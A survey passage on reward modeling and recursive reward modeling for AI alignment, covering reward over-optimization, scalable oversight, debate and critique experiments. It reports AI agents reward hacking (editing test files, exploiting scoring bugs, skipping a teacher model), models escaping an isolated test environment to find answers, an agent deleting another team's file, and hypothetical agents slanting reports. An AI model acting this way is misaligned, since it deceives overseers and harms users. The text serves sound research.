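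Some newer methods drop the reward model and train a language model directly on preference pairs, but over-optimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula used for RL fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 results give no explicit law for how the number of preference labels affects the curve. Combining several reward models reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to a 2024 paper cited in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026).

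The gold standard in these measurements is always correct, but human labelers make mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and some labelers apparently checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. As with the 2017 robot hand, more labels of the same kind would not have helped. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers more closely and reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers.

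Automatic checks avoid human error but return to hand-written rewards, which can have loopholes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models from several developers got impossibly high scores on its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. It found that the models could tell that users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Some of this resembles the tampering that seemed contrived in 2018. An agent that can edit files and run code has many more ways to reach its own scoring system than one that can only use a joystick.

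How often this happens now varies greatly between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so current training does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. These rates come from one firm's scenarios and do not measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

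*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents tasks in which they could cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into their programs. A language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) rebuilt an older set of grid-world safety tests in text form, because most known cases of reward hacking were discovered only after the fact, in leading systems that outsiders cannot easily study.

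### Unacceptable outcomes

Researchers can restart a simulation after any disaster, but Leike and colleagues pointed out that a real assistant must never send certain emails and a cooking robot must never use poison, so an agent has to learn about such outcomes without causing them. They proposed asking people to judge hypothetical situations, possibly described in words. They also proposed blocking dangerous actions, since an agent might accept a large negative reward to get a larger positive one later.

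Language models make it easy to get feedback on hypothetical cases, because a person can judge a dangerous answer before anyone acts on it. InstructGPT's training made little use of this. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, and the model usually followed harmful instructions. When asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The researchers left teaching the model to refuse to later work.

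Training itself can go badly wrong. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. Together, the reversals trained the model to produce fluent text with the lowest possible ratings. Labelers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to halt training.

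Agents with access to real systems can do damage beyond their own output. In a 2026 test of hacking skills, two OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and found the test's answers on another company's servers, according to *Your AIs don't do what you want*.

### The reward-result gap

Even with a perfect reward model, an agent may not behave as intended. Leike and colleagues define the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent's behavior appears to maximize. Most of the causes they list are learning problems, such as rewards that are too rare, too little exploration or stalled training. Their remedies include searching for situations in which the agent misbehaves and improving the reward model's uncertainty estimates.

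Later work has paid more attention to agents that learn well but pursue the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Every reward in training had been correct, so checking the reward model would not have revealed the problem.

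A language model could similarly learn to do whatever its grader rewards instead of what its user wants. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tested for this by training models on synthetic documents that made contrasting claims about what the grader prefers, then measuring how far each model's behavior shifted toward the stated preference. Apollo Research reports an average shift of 33% for an unmodified open-weight OpenAI model and 86% for a version deliberately trained to reward-hack. Because of that training, the second figure doesn't indicate how released models typically behave.

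This kind of gap is hard to detect from behavior alone, because a model that seeks reward and one that shares the user's goal act the same whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only somewhat. OpenAI found that by the end of RL aimed at improving capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about what was being rewarded that researchers struggled to tell whether a model had concluded it was being tested. If it had, its good behavior in the test, including a low measured rate of reward hacking, may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

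## Recursive reward modeling: using trained agents to judge harder tasks

Reward modeling needs someone who can tell a good result from a bad one. A person can judge a backflip, and usually a short summary, but not a long program in machine code or the effect of a new gene on an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which the person judges results with help from agents already trained on easier tasks through reward modeling.

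### The procedure

1. The person trains a first agent, A1, by ordinary reward modeling on a task that the person can judge unaided.
2. A1 helps the person judge the work of a second agent, A2, which is learning a harder task. These assisted judgments train the reward model for A2.
3. A2 helps the person judge A3, and so on.

The main example in the agenda is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge its work directly, a person would have to read every novel to the end. Instead, the person first trains separate helpers to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the prose. Each of these jobs covers a single aspect of the book and produces far less text than a novel. Most educated people could do them, so the person can judge the helpers' work. The person then rates each novel from the helpers' reports, and these ratings train the novelist's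 reward model.

Leike described how to set up such a hierarchy in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). His example was an agent that designs computer chips too complicated for any expert to fully understand. The person starts by listing what matters, such as speed and heat, and makes each item a separate evaluation task. If a report on heat is too technical to judge, the person splits that task again. Once every branch ends in something a person can judge, training proceeds from the bottom up.

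Consulting all these people and helpers about everything the main agent does would take too long, so a reward model learns to predict their combined verdict, and the main agent trains on the predictions. Leike expected human experts to write the breakdowns by hand, and he guessed that three to five levels would be enough for many tasks. At the time, the method was "only in the idea stage".

### Is judging easier than doing?

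The scheme depends on the agenda's assumption that judging is often easier than doing. If judging a novel were as hard as writing one, the helpers' tasks would be no easier than the novelist's, so the user couldn't start by training agents on easier tasks. Leike and colleagues argue that even yes-or-no questions fit the assumption if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

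By 2022 Leike was at OpenAI and wanted AI systems to do much of the research on alignment, with people checking the results. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) defends the assumption that evaluating work is easier than doing it, using examples from many fields. Sports fans can see who is winning, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working.

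Research is the example closest to his plan. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews together take about 12 hours. Two review committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, though if a quarter of papers get in, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, because reviewers can make the same mistakes.

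Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. The exceptions that matter most here involve an AI system that hides flaws on purpose. If reviewers won't run a program because it might contain malicious code, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

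Another difficult case is a system that designs drugs by predicting their effects on the body but cannot explain its predictions. A helper with the same ability couldn't explain them either, and human trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike proposes rejecting any work that comes without evidence a person can check, even though this throws away some good work. He doesn't expect recursive reward modeling to scale indefinitely, but he only needs it to scale until people can use it to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

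### Plans, objections and quantifiers

Leike and colleagues compare their method to problems in complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. In ordinary reward modeling, an agent proposes a behavior $x$ and the person decides whether it is acceptable, written $\varphi(x)$. The agent is looking for an $x$ that makes this true:

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there exists". Problems in the class NP have this form. A solution may be hard to find, but anyone can check it quickly. An example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once.

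A helper adds a second symbol, $\forall$, which means "for all". Leike explained this step in an online discussion after the agenda came out. One agent proposes a plan $x$, and another names its largest weakness $y$. The person decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or rejects the plan. If $\varphi(x,y)$ means that plan $x$ survives objection $y$, the planner wins when this is true and the critic wins when it is false. The planner is therefore looking for a plan that survives every possible objection:

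$$\exists x\; \forall y\; \varphi(x,y)$$

The person considers only the strongest objection, because a plan that withstands it will withstand the others too. Each further level of help adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for all", and complexity theorists generally believe that each alternation makes it possible to solve harder problems. Mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover a very broad range of tasks.

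The analogy is loose because it assumes perfect players. The formula describes what ideal agents could achieve, which may be far from what training produces. A trained critic might point out a small error in the budget but miss the flaw that would make the plan fail, and the person would then approve a bad plan. Real judgments are also rarely a plain yes or no, and many of the helpers in the agenda, including the one that summarizes the plot, don't look for the worst objection.

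### Iterated amplification and debate

In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, asked whether DeepMind was proposing anything new. Paul Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively, as one version of his framework, iterated amplification. The framework alternates between amplification, in which the current model helps an overseer (usually a person), and distillation, which trains a new model under this stronger overseer.

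Leike replied that his team had understood amplification quite differently when they developed their ideas, but he agreed that recursive reward modeling was an instance of it. Christiano also said it fits his framework, and he understood that the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently. Recursive reward modeling is therefore a special case of iterated amplification, with reward modeling as the distillation step.

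Leike's team originally took amplification to mean training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long shops and homes store them. The model learns to split up questions and combine the answers in the same way. Recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation, so the agent can do the task by any method. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, observes that such an agent can use ideas no human would have had and learn long-term strategies. This could make it more useful than an imitator, but also more dangerous.

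Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In this method, two copies of a model argue over a question in front of a person, who picks the winner. It relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Christiano said in the discussion that he and Irving expected debate and iterated amplification to either both work or both fail.

### Where the method could fail

If the evaluation leaves out an aspect of the task, the new agent may do anything with that aspect. In the novel example, none of the four helpers checks for originality, so the new agent could earn high ratings by retelling a famous book. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to break down the evaluation and another look for omissions. This helps only if the second agent notices what the person and the first agent missed.

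Mistakes may also build up. A flawed helper gives the person slightly wrong information, which makes the next agent's reward slightly wrong, and that agent may go on to help with a third. If each level spoiled 5% of the judgments that would otherwise have been right, only 77% would still be right after five levels. The real figure could be higher if agents catch each other's mistakes, as Leike and colleagues hope, or lower because RL tends to find and exploit the errors in a reward model. If errors stay within bounds and reward modeling works at each step, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. Leike said in the Future of Life Institute interview that his team had not yet done much work on this question.

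Hubinger is more concerned with agents that learn a goal other than the one rewarded. In recursive reward modeling, the person may rely on such an agent to spot problems in the next one. If several agents care about the final result and want different things, they could compete for control of the hierarchy, for instance by slanting their reports. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task would have no such motive, but Hubinger thinks it may be hard to verify that agents trained for long-term results care only about that score. In the version of the method that Hubinger analyzes, the person and the current model also look for signs of deception or other catastrophic behavior, and training reduces whatever they find. This requires much better tools for inspecting neural networks than existed in 2020.

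In 2022, Leike responded to this kind of worry by saying that developers can detect a wrong goal and retrain the agent, as long as they have a reward function they can trust in the new situation. But recursive reward modeling is supposed to provide such a reward function for hard tasks, so his reply depends on the rest of the method working.

Dai raised a different objection. People judge sensibly in familiar situations, but a very capable AI could change a user's surroundings until the user's judgment was no longer reliable. Leike agreed the problem was important and said DeepMind was thinking about it. He considered it outside the scope of the agenda, which deals with aligning one agent to one user because his team saw that as the hardest technical part. Dai answered that the two problems can't be neatly separated. If a user's preferences make sense only within a narrow range of situations,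 an agent that follows them outside that range may be doing what the user says without being aligned in any useful sense. Dai seems right, and recursion makes the problem more pressing because each human judgment influences more and more work that nobody has looked at.

### Experiments

A good test of recursive reward modeling needs a task that is too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for current agents to learn. In 2019 Leike found it difficult to think of such a task. One idea was to have a beginner judge chess positions with a helper that colors the squares under attack, but this would have added nothing to what chess programs could already do.

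**Summarizing books.** Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built something close to the plot-summary helper. A simple program cut a novel into short passages, and a model based on GPT-3 summarized each one. The same model then summarized groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, repeating this until one summary was left. Books with hundreds of thousands of words needed a hierarchy three levels deep. The model learned from human examples and comparisons in much the same way as the earlier Reddit summarizer. For the higher levels, the labelers worked from the summaries below instead of reading the whole book, which would have cost over 50 times as much per label.

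The model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. They usually included important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. The best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* covered his presidency but not his childhood or marriage, which took up much of the best human-written summary. The labeling method may contribute to such gaps, because a labeler who works from lower-level summaries can't mark down the next summary for omitting something they already left out.

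The experiment also gives some evidence on how errors spread. The model learned to summarize summaries written by earlier versions of itself, so its input changed whenever it improved. Wu and colleagues generally found that more training on the original passages improved the summaries one level up, although they didn't measure the effect systematically. Unlike the agenda's method, theirs splits up the task as well as the evaluation, and every level involves the same kind of work.

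In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticize summaries that answered a question about a short text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. The critiques also helped people find the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that others had written to mislead.

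Leike, a co-author, wrote that the result made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He also suggested that the labelers may not have been very careful. The models learned to write critiques by imitating human ones rather than by reward modeling. The experiment measured how many flaws people found, but did not use their judgments to train a better summarizer.

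Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model can detect that an answer is flawed with how well it can explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrows in larger models, so a model helping a person judge answers may detect flaws without explaining them to the person. Leike found the gap surprisingly small but worried that it did not shrink with model size. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained critic models to find bugs in code written by language models, again with a single level of assistance.

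**Critiques of critiques.** In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether a critique is easier to judge than the original answer, and whether each further level of critique is easier still. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice exam questions. At the next stage, other participants saw two of these answers with their reasoning, criticized them and gave their own answer. Participants in later stages also saw two critiques, and then two critiques of those critiques.

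Accuracy rose at every stage. On high school mathematics, it went from 66% for people working alone to 83%, 91% and finally 94%. Later stages draw on more people's work, so the researchers also compared them with majority votes that took the same total effort. Judging critiques of the answers gained 4 percentage points over a vote among first-level critiques in mathematics, but about 1 point or less in three of the other four subjects. Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points.

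The researchers then had AI models write the answers and critiques for questions on which the models did better than the participants. This is closer to the situation recursive reward modeling is meant for. The table shows how often the participants chose the right answer.

| Test and AI model | No help | Saw two AI answers | Also saw AI critiques | Also saw critiques of those critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
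| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

AI critiques helped in three of the four settings, but adding a second level of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four. Most of these differences are only a few questions, so the results don't show whether the second level helps.

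In most tests without people, the models' critiques did not improve on their first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right and one wrong answer, it ended up with the right one 55.5% of the time, little better than guessing. When both were wrong, it reached the right answer 1.1% of the time. These models are much weaker than current ones, and Wen and colleagues suggest training models specifically to write critiques.

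Only the book summaries and the critiques of critiques use more than one level of assistance. Wu and colleagues trained a model at each level, but the levels of their task were nearly identical. Wen and colleagues tested only how well people judge and did not train any agent on the results.

### Recent developments

In 2023, Leike still thought that ordinary human feedback wouldn't scale to systems people can't follow in detail. He told Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that such feedback assumes people understand what the system is doing. He named recursive reward modeling and debate among the methods of "scalable oversight", which use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks.

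Leike has since moved to Anthropic, where AI already does much of the evaluation. His *Alignment is not solved*, which looks back on 2025, describes an auditing agent that tries to provoke bad behavior from a model and a second model that judges the result. He credits this auditing with guiding large improvements in Anthropic's models. The auditing works partly because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His team spent much of the year on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, but made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Leike says that aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand is an unsolved problem.

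Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) approaches the problem by having AI look for better training methods. A weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The score was how much of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance the training closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding tasks, scoring 94% and 47%, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

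The researchers deliberately chose a problem with an objective score for this experiment, which was not a test of recursive reward modeling. Some of the agents cheated anyway. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and skipped the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They expect that as AI makes it easier to come up with ideas and run experiments, evaluation could become the bottleneck in alignment research.
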